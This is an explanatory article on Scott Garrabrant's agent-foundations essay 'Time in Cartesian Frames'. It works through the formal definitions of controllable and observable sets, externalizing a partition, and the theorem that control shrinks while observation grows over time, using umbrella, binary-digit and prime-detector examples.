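# Scott Garrabrant's "Time in Cartesian Frames": agents that observe and act over time

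## What is a Cartesian frame, and what can an agent control or observe in it?

"Time in Cartesian Frames" is an essay by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant on how to describe an agent that acts, learns something and then acts again. He posted it on 11 November 2020 as the last of twelve posts on Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a table that lists an agent's options, the states its environment can be in, and the outcome of each combination. The series belongs to agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to define choice, knowledge and agency precisely.

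In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Daniel Filan (2021) introduced Garrabrant as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with a doctorate in combinatorics from UCLA. Garrabrant stayed at MIRI until the end of June 2024, when the institute parted with its Agent Foundations team and the members continued as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024).

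In the usual model of an agent, the environment sends the agent an observation, the agent sends back an action, and the two keep taking turns. This model assumes inputs, outputs and an order of events. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which begins the series, Garrabrant (2020) objects that real agents are parts of the world they act on, and that the border between the two is often unclear. For example, a speaker's output could be the movement of the mouth or the words, and if two agents each decide by predicting what the other will decide, it is unclear whose decision comes first. Garrabrant therefore takes only the table of choices and outcomes as given, and tries to derive inputs, outputs and time from it. He hopes the derived notions will handle unclear cases better than notions fixed in advance.

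### Worlds, partitions and frames

A possible world is one complete history of everything the model describes, and W is the set of all possible worlds. The modeller decides how much each world includes, which could be every particle or only two facts.

A partition of W divides it into non-empty, non-overlapping parts that together make up W. Garrabrant suggested to Filan that one can view a partition as a question, with one part for each answer. If each part of one partition lies inside a part of another, the first refines the second, and the second is coarser. For example, "Which month is it?" refines "Which season is it?" if no season starts in the middle of a month.

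A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of ways the agent can be, E is the set of ways the environment can be, and · assigns a world a·e in W to each pair (a, e). If A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and worlds as entries.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version of the theory for philosophers, describes a Cartesian frame as a generalised form of the decision matrix that decision theorists draw to compare acts under different states of nature. Decision theorists use the matrix to work out which act is best, but the theory of frames only describes the acts, without modelling what the agent wants or will do.

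A Cartesian frame assumes that the agent is free to pick any row. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of the series that this assumption prevents us from applying a frame directly to deterministic physical laws. A frame models agency from the agent's perspective, once somebody has decided to treat part of the world as making choices. Shah also warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

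### The umbrella, and what an agent can control

Garrabrant's main example is a person who may take an umbrella (u) or not (n), on a day that may bring rain (r) or sun (s). There are four possible worlds: ur, us, nr and ns. If the person has to choose without seeing the weather, the frame is 2 by 2:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

If the person can look outside first, two more plans become possible: take the umbrella only if it rains (u↔r), or only if it is sunny (u↔s). The frame is now 4 by 2:

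| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** | nr | us |

What takes the place of outputs in this theory is a collection of sets of worlds. A set S of worlds amounts to a property that the world may have, such as "there is an umbrella". S is *ensurable* if some row lies wholly inside S, and *preventable* if some row lies wholly outside it:

- Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a·e ∈ S for all e ∈ E}
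- Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a·e ∉ S for all e ∈ E}

S is *controllable* if the agent can guarantee S and can also rule it out, whatever the environment does.

In the 2-by-2 frame, exactly two sets are controllable: {ur, us} (having an umbrella) and {nr, ns} (not having one). In the 4-by-2 frame, {ur, ns} and {nr, us} are also controllable, because the person sees the weather and can make the umbrella match the rain, by following u↔r, or fail to match it, by following u↔s. The matrix gives no reason to treat u and n as basic acts and the other two rows as policies built from them, and Garrabrant does not do so. One could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and treat "always take it" as the compound plan.

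A third version of the example shows how demanding controllability is. This version adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent exists, so every row has the same entry, m, in that column. The agent now controls nothing, because it cannot prevent any set that contains m or ensure any set that doesn't. It can still ensure the weaker property "if there is no meteor, there is an umbrella", and Garrabrant allows that one might prefer to count ensurable sets as the agent's outputs.

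### What an agent can observe

One might expect observation to be an event, such as a glance at the sky. In a frame it is a feature of the list of options. An agent observes whether S holds if it can make its choice depend on S in every possible way. Formally, S is *observable* in C if for every pair of options a₀ and a₁ in A there is an option a in A such that, for every e in E,

- if a·e ∈ S, then a·e = a₀·e;
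- if a·e ∉ S, then a·e = a₁·e.

The row a carries out the conditional policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁".

Let S be the set {ur, nr}, the worlds where it rains. Rain is not observable in the 2-by-2 frame, because the policy "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would need a row with the entries ur and ns, and there is no such row. Only the empty set and W are observable there, and observing them gives no information. In the 4-by-2 frame, each row consists of what happens in rain and what happens in sun, and all four combinations are present. For any two rows, the rain entry of one and the sun entry of the other therefore form a row of the table, so both rain and sun are observable.

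Shah remarks that this criterion is all-or-nothing. If we delete the row u↔s (taking an umbrella exactly when it is sunny) from the larger table, rain is no longer observable, because one conditional policy is missing. Yet the person can still follow the useful policy of taking an umbrella exactly when it rains.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

The definitions imply that if S is observable, each column of the matrix lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Garrabrant calls this the first interesting result about frames.

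Suppose some column e were mixed, with a₀·e outside S and a₁·e inside S. Since S is observable, there is a row a for the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise do a₁". If the entry a·e is in S, it must equal a₀·e, which is not in S. If a·e is not in S, it must equal a₁·e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

If S is controllable, one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so every column is mixed. A nonempty environment has at least one column, so S cannot be observable. With no columns, every condition holds vacuously and the theorem fails. The same reasoning shows that an agent can both ensure and observe S only if every entry in the matrix is in S.

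An agent can observe a property only if the environment alone determines it, but that condition is not sufficient. In the 2-by-2 umbrella frame, each column is all rain or all sun, so the environment alone determines the weather. The agent still can't observe the weather, because it has no rows that let it respond to it.

The definition of observation gives the opposite of what one might expect in two extreme cases. An agent with only one option, row a, observes every set of worlds S, because its only conditional policy is "if S, do a; otherwise do a", and a itself carries that out. At the other extreme, the environment has only one column, so choosing a row amounts to choosing the world. This agent controls every property that is neither certain nor impossible, and it observes only the trivial properties that remain.

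Garrabrant replies that the theory concerns choices, and that the nearest thing to an input in such a theory is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. An agent with full control could always falsify the fact it was conditioning on. The reply is consistent, but it means that "observe" here differs from "know". A stone modelled as an agent with one option observes everything, but with a second option it may observe nothing. Adding options can therefore reduce what an agent can observe, though it never reduces what the agent can control.

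In exchange, Garrabrant gets a first hint of time. If the facts an agent can observe never overlap with the facts it can control, it is natural to think of the observable facts as already settled when the agent acts. This gives something like a before and an after, even though the matrix doesn't explicitly represent time.

### Recovering the order of moves

Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their matrices are the same after merging duplicate rows and duplicate columns, apart from the names and order of the rows and columns. Garrabrant and colleagues ignore duplicates because two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act for the agent.

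These ideas are familiar from game theory, which describes a game in two ways. The *extensive form* is a tree showing who moves when and what each player knows at the time. The *normal form* is a table of strategies, where a strategy is a complete plan for every situation a player might face. Game theorists routinely convert trees into tables. In Garrabrant's example, the ultimatum game, one player offers the other 6 or 3 out of 12, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The responder has four strategies: accept either offer, accept only the 6, accept only the 3, or refuse both. What an agent can observe depends on how finely the worlds are described. If the worlds record the offer and the answer, the game has the same structure as the 4-by-2 umbrella frame, with the offer in place of the weather. If they record only the payoffs, the offer is no longer observable, because a refusal leads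 to the same world in both columns.

Garrabrant's series studies the reverse problem, which is when one can tell who moved first, and who knew what, from the table without its labels. Only the pattern of equal and unequal entries is then left to go on. Garrabrant compares this to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who infers causal diagrams from a joint probability distribution. The frame takes the place of the distribution, and control, observation and time take the place of the diagram.

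Economists had worked on the same question a generation earlier. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, showed how to define information sets, which represent what a player knows when moving, from a table with its duplicates merged. Their 1994 paper, *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a tree to represent a table in their sense, and an algorithm that finds such a tree if there is one. Their information sets pick out situations where a player can make certain decisions as if knowing that the opponents had chosen from some subset of their strategies. This is close to Garrabrant's observability, but in a frame the agent must be able to condition its whole choice on an observable set, not just certain decisions.

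There are limits to what one can recover. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, take a game in which player 1 may stop or continue, then player 2 may stop or continue, then player 1 chooses once more. Player 1 has four strategies, but the two that stop at once are duplicates, and merging them leaves a table of three rows and two columns:

| | player 2 stops | player 2 continues |
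|---|---|---|
| **stop at once** | ω₁ | ω₁ |
| **continue, then stop** | ω₂ | ω₃ |
| **continue twice** | ω₂ | ω₄ |

No tree has exactly this table as its normal form. Player 1 has three strategies and so can have only one decision point, since two would give at least four. Player 2 likewise has only one. If player 1 moved first, two of the rows would have to be constant, but only one is. If player 2 moved first, one column would have to be constant, but neither is. To rebuild the tree, one has to know which strategies were merged. Biextensional equivalence involves the same merging, so a frame cannot in general replace a tree. This does not affect Garrabrant's definitions of control and observation, which apply to the table directly and give the same results after duplicates are merged.

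A harder problem for the series is that a row has no internal structure. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Here, cooperating means pushing a button every day for five years. In the theory so far, "push the button every day for five years" is a single element of A. Suppose a player finds out in the second year that the other has given up, and stops pushing too. One row can represent that whole plan. But the other player's giving up is not observable in the frame, because the first year's pushing could not depend on it. The definition cannot capture the fact that the player learned of it in time to act on it in the other four years.

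## How does the post describe an agent that learns something between two choices?

*Time in Cartesian Frames* uses a much smaller example than five years of button-pushing. Two players, Yosef and Zoe, write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. The possible worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111.

The frame takes Yosef's side, so Zoe is the environment. She moves after seeing the first digit, which gives her four strategies: write 0, write 1, copy the first digit, or negate it (write the opposite digit). Yosef needs a first digit and a rule for the third. The rule can be to write 0, to write 1, to copy Zoe's digit or to negate it. Two first digits and four rules make eight rows:

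| Yosef | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe negates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then negate** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| **1, then negate** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

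For example, if Yosef plays "1, then copy" against a Zoe who copies, he writes 1, she writes 1, and he writes 1 again, which gives 111.

Yosef cannot observe the second digit, because an observable set never splits a column and here two columns are split. When Zoe copies, the second digit is 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four. When she negates, it is the other way round.

Yosef also cannot follow the conditional policy "if the second digit is 0, start with 0; if it is 1, start with 1". If Zoe always writes the opposite of his digit, he fails with either choice. For example, if he starts with 0, she writes 1, so he should have started with 1.

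Still, in four of the eight rows Yosef uses Zoe's digit, either copying or negating it. He can observe it for the purpose of choosing the third digit, but not the first. As with the button-pushing, the definition of observability does not capture this. Garrabrant says there are many ways to express it, and picks one he calls externalizing.

### Externalizing the first digit

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame and T a partition of the possible worlds. Part of the agent's choice determines which set in T the world belongs to, and externalizing T means redrawing the frame so that this part counts as environment.

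1. Sort the agent's options into groups. Options a and a′ belong to the same group if, for every e in E, the worlds a·e and a′·e lie in the same part of T. Let B be the set of groups.
2. An option of the new agent is a function q that picks one row from each group, so that q(b) ∈ b for every b in B. Write A/B for the set of these functions.
3. A state of the new environment is a pair (b, e), which consists of a group and a state of the old environment.
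4. The resulting world is q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b)·e. The environment names the group, q supplies a row from that group, and the old table gives the entry.

The new frame is External_T(C) = (A/B, B × E, ⋆).

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the construction with a team of two players. Player 1 picks a group, which narrows down what the team will do without settling it. Player 2 has a response to each group, and the two choices together determine what the team does. In the digit game, both players are Yosef, at different times. The later Yosef is a *multiplicative subagent* of the original one, an agent that makes part of a larger agent's choice while the rest of that choice counts as part of its environment.

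Now let T be the partition by first digit. The top four rows of the table always agree on the first digit, and so do the bottom four, which gives two groups of four. The new agent picks one row from each group, so it has 4 × 4 = 16 options. The new environment has 2 × 4 = 8 states, but they form four pairs of duplicates. For instance, if the first digit is 0, it makes no difference whether Zoe writes 0 or copies it. After merging the duplicates, one column remains for each way of filling in the first two digits.

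Four of the sixteen rows are those in which Yosef writes 0 at the end whenever the first digit is 0:

| third digit after a first 0 / after a first 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 / 0** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| **0 / 1** | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| **0 / copy** | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
| **0 / negate** | 000 | 010 | 101 | 110 |

The other twelve rows have the same right-hand halves, with 001 and 011, 000 and 011, or 001 and 010 on the left.

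Taking the first choice away from Yosef doubles the length of his list because he now needs plans for both possible first digits. When he chooses the first digit himself, a full strategy names that digit and a third digit for each of the four possible openings, which makes 2 × 16 = 32 strategies. But if he starts with 0, he never acts on his plans for a game that starts with 1. Strategies that differ only in those unused plans give identical rows, and merging them reduces the 32 to 8. When the environment chooses the first digit, either digit may come up, so Yosef's plans for both matter. The longer list gives him no extra power, and he no longer controls the first digit.

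The second digit is now observable. It is 0 throughout columns 00 and 10 and 1 throughout the other two, and the sixteen rows contain every way of assigning a third digit to the four columns. So there is a row for every policy that depends on the second digit, just as the 4-by-2 umbrella frame has a row for every policy that depends on the weather.

One can also externalize the other half of the choice and keep the earlier Yosef as the agent. His frame has two rows, one for each first digit. After merging, it has sixteen columns, because Zoe and the later Yosef together determine which world follows a 0 and which follows a 1. In some columns, such as the one that pairs 000 with 110, the second digit differs between the two rows. The earlier Yosef therefore can't observe the second digit, though the later Yosef can.

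Garrabrant turns the example into a general definition. For partitions V and T of the possible worlds, V is *observable in C after time T* if V is observable in External_T(C).

If T is the moment just after Yosef's first move, the second digit counts as observable after T, even though Zoe has not yet written it. The definition concerns all the choices the agent has left from T onwards, and Yosef's only remaining choice is the third digit, which he picks after Zoe has moved. Setting T later, when two digits are on the page, gives the same frame because the rows fall into the same two groups.

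An event can be over and still be unobservable. In the 2-by-2 umbrella frame, both rows have the same weather in each column, so they form a single group. Externalizing the weather therefore leaves the frame unchanged, and the weather remains unobservable.

### Partitions as moments

A partition of the possible worlds can represent a moment in time because each world is a complete history. Histories that are the same up to that moment go into the same part. The partition by first digit represents the moment between Yosef's first move and Zoe's move, when 000 and 011 have not yet diverged but 000 and 100 have. After Zoe's move there are four parts, one for each pair of opening digits. An earlier moment gives a coarser partition, because histories that agree up to a late moment also agree up to any earlier one.

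Garrabrant claims only that some partitions represent times. The partition by third digit, for example, corresponds to no moment in the game, because it groups 000 with 110 even though they differ from the first move on. Externalizing is defined for any partition T, including this one, so it is up to the modeller to choose partitions that make sense as moments.

Garrabrant calls this the multiplicative or *updateless* view of time, in which possible worlds become distinguished from one another as time passes, without any being removed. He contrasts it with an additive or updateful view, in which each moment corresponds to the set of worlds still possible, and that set shrinks over time. If Yosef starts with 0, the updateful view removes the four numbers that begin with 1, while the updateless view keeps all eight numbers and sorts them into two parts.

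The digit game shows how the two views are related. Deleting the bottom four rows of Yosef's original table is an example of what Garrabrant and colleagues call committing, in which an agent restricts itself to some of its options. Once duplicate columns are merged, the remaining table has four rows and two columns. It has the same structure as the umbrella frame with a window, with Zoe's digit in place of the weather, and the second digit is observable in it. Deleting the top four rows instead gives a second table of the same kind. Each row of the sixteen-row frame is a choice of one row from each of these two tables.

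In this example, Yosef can use Zoe's digit on both views, but the views differ over who the later Yosef is. The updateful view has two possible later agents, each with four options and each in a world where the first digit is known. The updateless view has one later agent, whose plan also covers the case that did not happen. Garrabrant considers the updateless view better motivated but does not argue for it in the post.

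### Worlds that logic rules out

A Cartesian frame requires a set of possible worlds, including ones that never come about. Garrabrant thinks this fits badly with *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. In a comment under the post, he calls extending Cartesian frames to cover it "a major open problem".

For example, someone who has not worked out whether 91 is prime may learn the answer in the same way as they learn that it is raining. But 91 is 7 × 13, so no coherent history contains a prime 91. If W holds only coherent histories, the answer does not distinguish any world from any other, and a theory that treats learning as telling worlds apart cannot describe what the person learned. If W also holds histories in which 91 is prime, the modeller has to decide what else is true in them, and arithmetic does not determine that.

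In another comment, Garrabrant discusses a puzzle called *agent simulates predictor*. As he describes it, an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and must then choose, but its choice determines whether it receives the proof. The proof comes before the choice in clock time, but Garrabrant would like to say that deciding how to respond to such a proof comes earlier in "logical time", so that the whole proof is not a true input to the decision. He hopes that frames will help with this, but he does not specify in the post which partition would represent a moment of logical time.

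### Is learning the same as describing the world more coarsely?

In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post of the series, Garrabrant had shown that an agent may be able to observe more when the modeller describes the world in less detail. This seemed to him so similar to learning something at a particular time that he also wondered whether his account of learning might be a special case of what he had already defined.

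Garrabrant's example is a machine that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The number's primality causes no logical trouble here, because it depends on which number the machine receives, and that is an ordinary fact about the world. Computing the answer makes the machine hot. The machine can also answer without computing anything, and either stay cool or get hot by wasting energy. Three letters describe each world: the number is prime (P) or not (N), the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and the machine is hot (H) or cool (C).

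| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | PAH | NAH |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | PIH | NIH |
| **say "prime" without thinking** | PAC | NIC |
| **say "not prime" without thinking** | PIC | NAC |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | PAH | NIH |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | PIH | NAH |

Primality is not observable in this frame. The policy "if the number is prime, say 'prime' without thinking; otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking" would need a row with the entries PAC and NAC, but the machine cannot be right in both cases and stay cool. If we delete the third letter, primality becomes observable, because only four distinct rows remain and they contain every combination of accurate and inaccurate answers.

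Garrabrant explains that following a conditional policy has to look exactly like following one of the two simple policies. Finding out whether the number is prime leaves a trace inside the machine, so the conditional policy meets this requirement only if the description omits that trace.

In February 2021 a commenter on the post used this example against the proposed unification. The commenter changed every C to an H instead of deleting the third letter. This has the same effect but keeps both frames over the same set of worlds. The commenter claimed that no partition V makes External_V(C), where C now stands for the prime-detector frame, equivalent to the resulting heated frame.

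The proof compares the frames' *images*, the sets of worlds that appear in their tables. Externalizing never changes the image. Every entry q(b)·e of the new table comes from the old one, and every old entry a·e appears in the new one when the environment chooses the group that contains a and the new agent picks a from it. Merging duplicate rows and columns also leaves the image unchanged. The original frame's image contains all eight worlds, but the heated frame's contains only the four that end in H, so the two can't be equivalent.

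The argument is sound, and the digit game gives a matching argument in the other direction, so neither operation is a special case of the other. Coarsening relabels a table's entries but doesn't change the list of options, so it can't turn Yosef's eight rows into sixteen distinct ones.

The commenter presented the result only as "suggestive", and a weaker connection is still possible. Externalizing can also make primality observable in the prime-detector example, if one picks a suitable moment. Suppose the machine first either answers at once, staying cool, or starts to heat up. Let V record which kind of number it received, whether it is hot and, if it is cool, what it answered. The four hot rows always agree on V and form one group, while each of the two cool rows is a group by itself. The new agent therefore has four options, which differ only in what it does once it is hot. These cover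 all four combinations of accurate and inaccurate answers, so primality is observable after time V. Heat is the obstacle for both methods, but coarsening drops it from the description, while externalizing keeps it and treats the decision to heat up as already made.

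## What happens to an agent's control and knowledge as time passes?

Externalizing the first digit describes Yosef at one moment. To follow an agent from start to finish, Garrabrant takes a chain of partitions T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ, each refining the one before it. T₀ puts every possible world in a single part, so nothing is settled yet, and Tₙ puts each world in its own part, so everything is settled. Externalizing the same frame C with respect to each partition produces a sequence of frames, where C_Tᵢ is short for External_Tᵢ(C).

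At the start of the sequence, the partition T₀ has only one part, so all options agree about it and form a single group. This makes C_T₀ the same as C, as long as the agent has any options. At the end of the sequence, two options belong to the same group only if they lead to the same world in every column. Once the environment has chosen the group, the agent has nothing left to decide, so C_Tₙ has one row after merging.

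### Each later agent is part of the earlier one

Garrabrant compares a multiplicative subagent to a football player on a team. Formally, C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are three sets X, Y and Z, and a function f that assigns a world to each triple (x, y, z), such that up to biextensional equivalence

- C has the options X and the environment Y × Z;
- D has the options X × Y and the environment Z.

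D chooses both x and y. C chooses only x, and treats y as part of its surroundings.

Garrabrant proves that if U refines V, then External_U(C) is a multiplicative subagent of External_V(C). Options that agree about U also agree about V, so each group for V (a coarse group) is made up of one or more groups for U (fine groups). After V, the agent needs a row for each coarse group, and it can choose these rows in two steps:

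- y picks one fine group inside each coarse group;
- x picks one row from each fine group.

Let z be a pair (b, e), where b is a coarse group and e is a state of the original environment. The resulting world is f(x, y, z) = x(y(b))·e. If the agent chooses both x and y, it can make any selection of rows from the coarse groups, which gives External_V(C) with some duplicate rows. If the environment chooses y, then y and b together determine a fine group, which gives External_U(C) with some duplicate columns.

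In the digit game, one coarse group of eight rows splits into two fine groups of four between T₀ and T₁. Here y is Yosef's first digit and x is one of the sixteen plans for the third digit. The 2 × 16 = 32 pairs of y and x are the same 32 strategies that merge into the eight rows of Yosef's original table.

### Slices of an agent

C_Tᵢ represents the agent from Tᵢ onwards, including all its remaining choices. Garrabrant considers this more natural than dividing an agent into single moments, though his definitions allow both. If C has the options X and is part of a larger agent with the options X × Y and the environment Z, then the teammate with the options Y and the environment X × Z is a *sister* of C. A sister of C_Tᵢ₊₁ inside C_Tᵢ makes the choices between Tᵢ and Tᵢ₊₁.

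In the digit game this gives three slices, with 2, 1 and 16 options. Yosef first chooses a digit, then has no choice while Zoe moves, and finally chooses a third digit for each of the four possible pairs of first two digits.

In general, a team cannot be rebuilt from its members' tables. Suppose two people each set one switch for the same light, and flipping either switch always changes whether the light is on. Each person's table has two options and two distinct columns, with "up" turning the light on in one column and off in the other. If we add a third switch, set by the environment, each person's table stays the same, but the pair no longer controls the light because the outcome always depends on the third switch. A list of slices therefore needs additional information about how the slices fit together.

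### Why control shrinks and observation grows

Write Ctrl(C) for the collection of sets controllable in C, and Obs(C) for the observable ones. Garrabrant's main theorem about time is that whenever i ≤ j,

- Ctrl(C_Tᵢ) ⊇ Ctrl(C_Tⱼ);
- Obs(C_Tᵢ) ⊆ Obs(C_Tⱼ).

As time passes, the set of properties the agent can control shrinks or stays the same, while the set of properties it can condition on grows or stays the same.

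The earlier agent can ensure any set that the later agent can. Suppose the later agent can ensure S, so there is an x₀ with f(x₀, y, z) ∈ S for every y and z. The earlier agent can choose x₀ together with any y₀, and f(x₀, y₀, z) will be in S for every z. A plan that works whatever happened earlier also works for an agent that decides what happens earlier. The same argument applied to the complement of S covers preventable sets, so the result also holds for controllable sets, which are both ensurable and preventable.

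To prove the result for observation, suppose the agent can observe S after V, and U refines V. We need to show that for any two plans q₀ and q₁ available after U, there is also a plan for "if S, do q₀; otherwise do q₁".

1. Take a fine group b and the coarse group b′ that contains it. The rows q₀(b) and q₁(b) both lie in b′.
2. Since S is observable after V, there is a row r in b′ that matches q₀(b) wherever r's entry is in S, and matches q₁(b) everywhere else.
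3. The new plan may only use r if r lies in the fine group b. In every column, r has the same entry as q₀(b) or q₁(b). Those two entries lie in the same part of U, because both rows belong to b. So r agrees with both rows about U, and it lies in b too.
4. Doing this for every fine group gives a plan q₂, with q₂(b) = r, that carries out the conditional policy.

Step 3 works because the groups come from a partition of the possible worlds. The argument about control applies to every member of a team, but the argument about observation does not apply to all of them. For example, suppose two flatmates can see the weather and decide together whether to take an umbrella. One decides what to do if it rains, and the other decides whether to do the same or the opposite if it is sunny. Between them they can choose any row of the 4-by-2 umbrella frame, so the team observes rain. The first flatmate alone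 has only two options and can't follow one in rain and the other in sun, so rain is not observable for that flatmate. No partition of the four worlds divides the decision this way, so the example does not contradict the theorem.

### Errors in the series

The proofs of these results contain a few misprints. For instance, the proof about control gives both frames the same definition at one point. The arguments are sound once we correct the misprints.

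Another claim about control was simply wrong. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, considered an agent that first picks which of two games to play. He originally claimed that such an agent controls exactly the sets that it controls in one game or the other. Ramana Kumar, who has also worked on a computer-checked formalization of the series, posted a counterexample with two worlds, x and y:

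| | first game, column a | first game, column b | second game, column a | second game, column b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **row a** | y | x | x | y |
| **row b** | x | x | y | y |

The agent can guarantee x but not rule it out in the first game, and can rule it out but not guarantee it in the second. It controls nothing in either game, but if it can choose which game to play, it controls x. Garrabrant deleted the claim and called the mistake a danger of "trivial" proofs. He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurable sets, for which the corresponding rule holds except in a degenerate case.

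The theorem about time also moves from ensurable sets to controllable ones, and here the inference is valid. If the earlier agent can ensure every set the later agent can ensure, and prevent every set the later agent can prevent, then it can also control every set the later agent can control, since controlling a set means being able to both ensure and prevent it. The inference fails for the deleted claim because that claim concerned a union, where a set may be ensurable because of one game and preventable because of the other.

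Readers also found gaps in the eleventh post, which gives several equivalent definitions of observability. One proof failed for frames with duplicate columns, and some of the definitions gave different results for agents with no options. The theorem about time uses only the original definition, so these gaps do not affect it.

### Counting what Yosef controls and observes

We can check the theorem on Yosef's frame by counting. The numbers follow from Garrabrant's definitions but do not appear in his post. There are 2⁸ = 256 sets of possible worlds, and we count rows after merging duplicates.

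| moment | rows | observable sets | ensurable sets | controllable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 8 | 2 | 207 | 162 |
| **after the first digit** | 16 | 16 | 81 | 16 |
| **after the second digit** | 16 | 16 | 81 | 16 |
| **after the third digit** | 1 | 256 | 1 | 0 |

We can count the observable sets using Garrabrant's lemma that an observable set contains either all of a column or none of it. At the start, the columns overlap. The column where Zoe writes 0 shares 000 with the one where she copies. The copying column also shares 110 with the one where she writes 1, which in turn shares 010 with the one where she negates. An observable set that contains one column must therefore contain all of them, so the only observable sets are the empty set and W.

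To count the sets Yosef can ensure at the start, we can group the eight numbers into four pairs that differ only in the third digit (000 and 001, 010 and 011, and so on). Two pairs begin with 0 and two begin with 1. If Yosef starts with 0, his rule for the third digit selects one number from each pair that begins with 0, and he can make any such selection. So he can ensure S by starting with 0 exactly when S contains at least one number from each of those two pairs. S can contain neither number in a pair, just the first, just the second, or both, and three of these four options work. So 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16 combinations for the two pairs work and 7 fail. The same holds for starting with 1. Both starts fail for 7 × 7 = 49 of the 256 possible sets, so he can ensure the other 207.

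By symmetry, he can also prevent 207 sets. He can neither ensure nor prevent four sets: "the second digit is 0", "the second digit is 1", "the second digit equals the first" and "the second digit differs from the first". Zoe guarantees exactly these properties with her four strategies. The other 252 sets are ensurable, preventable or both, so 207 + 207 − 252 = 162 are both, and hence controllable.

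After the first digit, each column consists of one pair, and the sixteen rows contain every way of selecting one number from each pair. The counts are then much easier:

- S is observable if it is a union of pairs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sets.
- S is ensurable if it contains at least one number from each pair, which gives 3⁴ = 81.
- S is controllable if it contains exactly one number from each pair, which gives 2⁴ = 16.

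Yosef can no longer control "the first digit is 0", but he still controls "the third digit is 0" and "the third digit equals the second".

Zoe's move changes none of these numbers, because Yosef's options fall into the same two groups before and after it.

After the third digit, one row remains, with one column for each number. All 256 sets are observable and none is controllable.

### Is time an exchange of control for observation?

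Garrabrant concludes that one can think of time as "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control of the world and gains the ability to condition on it. The step after Yosef's first digit fits this description well, because he gives up most of his control and in return can make the third digit depend on the first two.

The last step fits less well. The number of observable sets rises from 16 to 256, but Yosef has only one option left, so he can't base a choice on what he observes. He observes all 256 sets only trivially, as any agent with one option does. If "knowledge" means information that an agent can use, his knowledge does not grow at this step.

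An agent can also lose control without getting anything in return. Suppose a person calls a coin toss but does not see how the coin lands. If the person calls heads, they then decide whether to take an umbrella; if they call tails, a friend decides. The possible worlds record only whether the call was right and whether there is an umbrella. At the start, the person controls two sets, "there is an umbrella" and "there is no umbrella", because they can call heads and then make the decision themselves.

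Externalizing whether the call was right makes the call part of the environment, and if the call was tails, the friend decides. The person therefore no longer controls anything. The person also can't make the umbrella depend on whether the call was right, because the coin is still hidden. The number of controllable sets falls from two to zero, while the observable sets are still just the empty set and W. The theorem guarantees only that control does not increase and observation does not decrease, so a loss of control need not bring a gain in observation.

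### The theorem does not determine the order of events

The theorem holds for any chain of refinements, including chains that don't follow the order of the game. We can settle the three digits in a different order and count again. Each cell below lists the four stages from "nothing settled" to "everything settled".

| order in which the digits are settled | rows | observable sets | controllable sets |
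|---|---|---|---|
| **first, second, third** | 8, 16, 16, 1 | 2, 16, 16, 256 | 162, 16, 16, 0 |
| **second, first, third** | 8, 16, 16, 1 | 2, 16, 16, 256 | 162, 16, 16, 0 |
| **third, second, first** | 8, 4, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 256, 256 | 162, 0, 0, 0 |

The last chain begins with the third digit. Two of Yosef's eight rows always end in 0, so they form a group, and the two that always end in 1 form another. The other four rows copy or negate Zoe's digit. Each has a different pattern of third digits across the four columns, so each forms its own group. The new agent picks one row from each group, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 options. It can observe the third digit, which adds two observable sets to the two trivial ones.

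When the environment picks a group with only one row, the agent cannot affect the result, and each of the eight numbers can occur this way. The only set the agent can ensure is therefore W, which means it controls nothing. If the second digit is settled as well, every row is in its own group and the agent has only one option.

Control shrinks and observation grows along this chain too, although Yosef writes the third digit last. The true order can't be identified as the one in which the agent keeps control for longest, because he keeps it just as long in the chain that begins with the second digit. When Zoe copies, the second digit equals Yosef's first, so sorting his options by the second digit gives the same two groups as sorting them by the first. The two chains produce exactly the same frames, so the modeller has to supply the order by choosing the chain.

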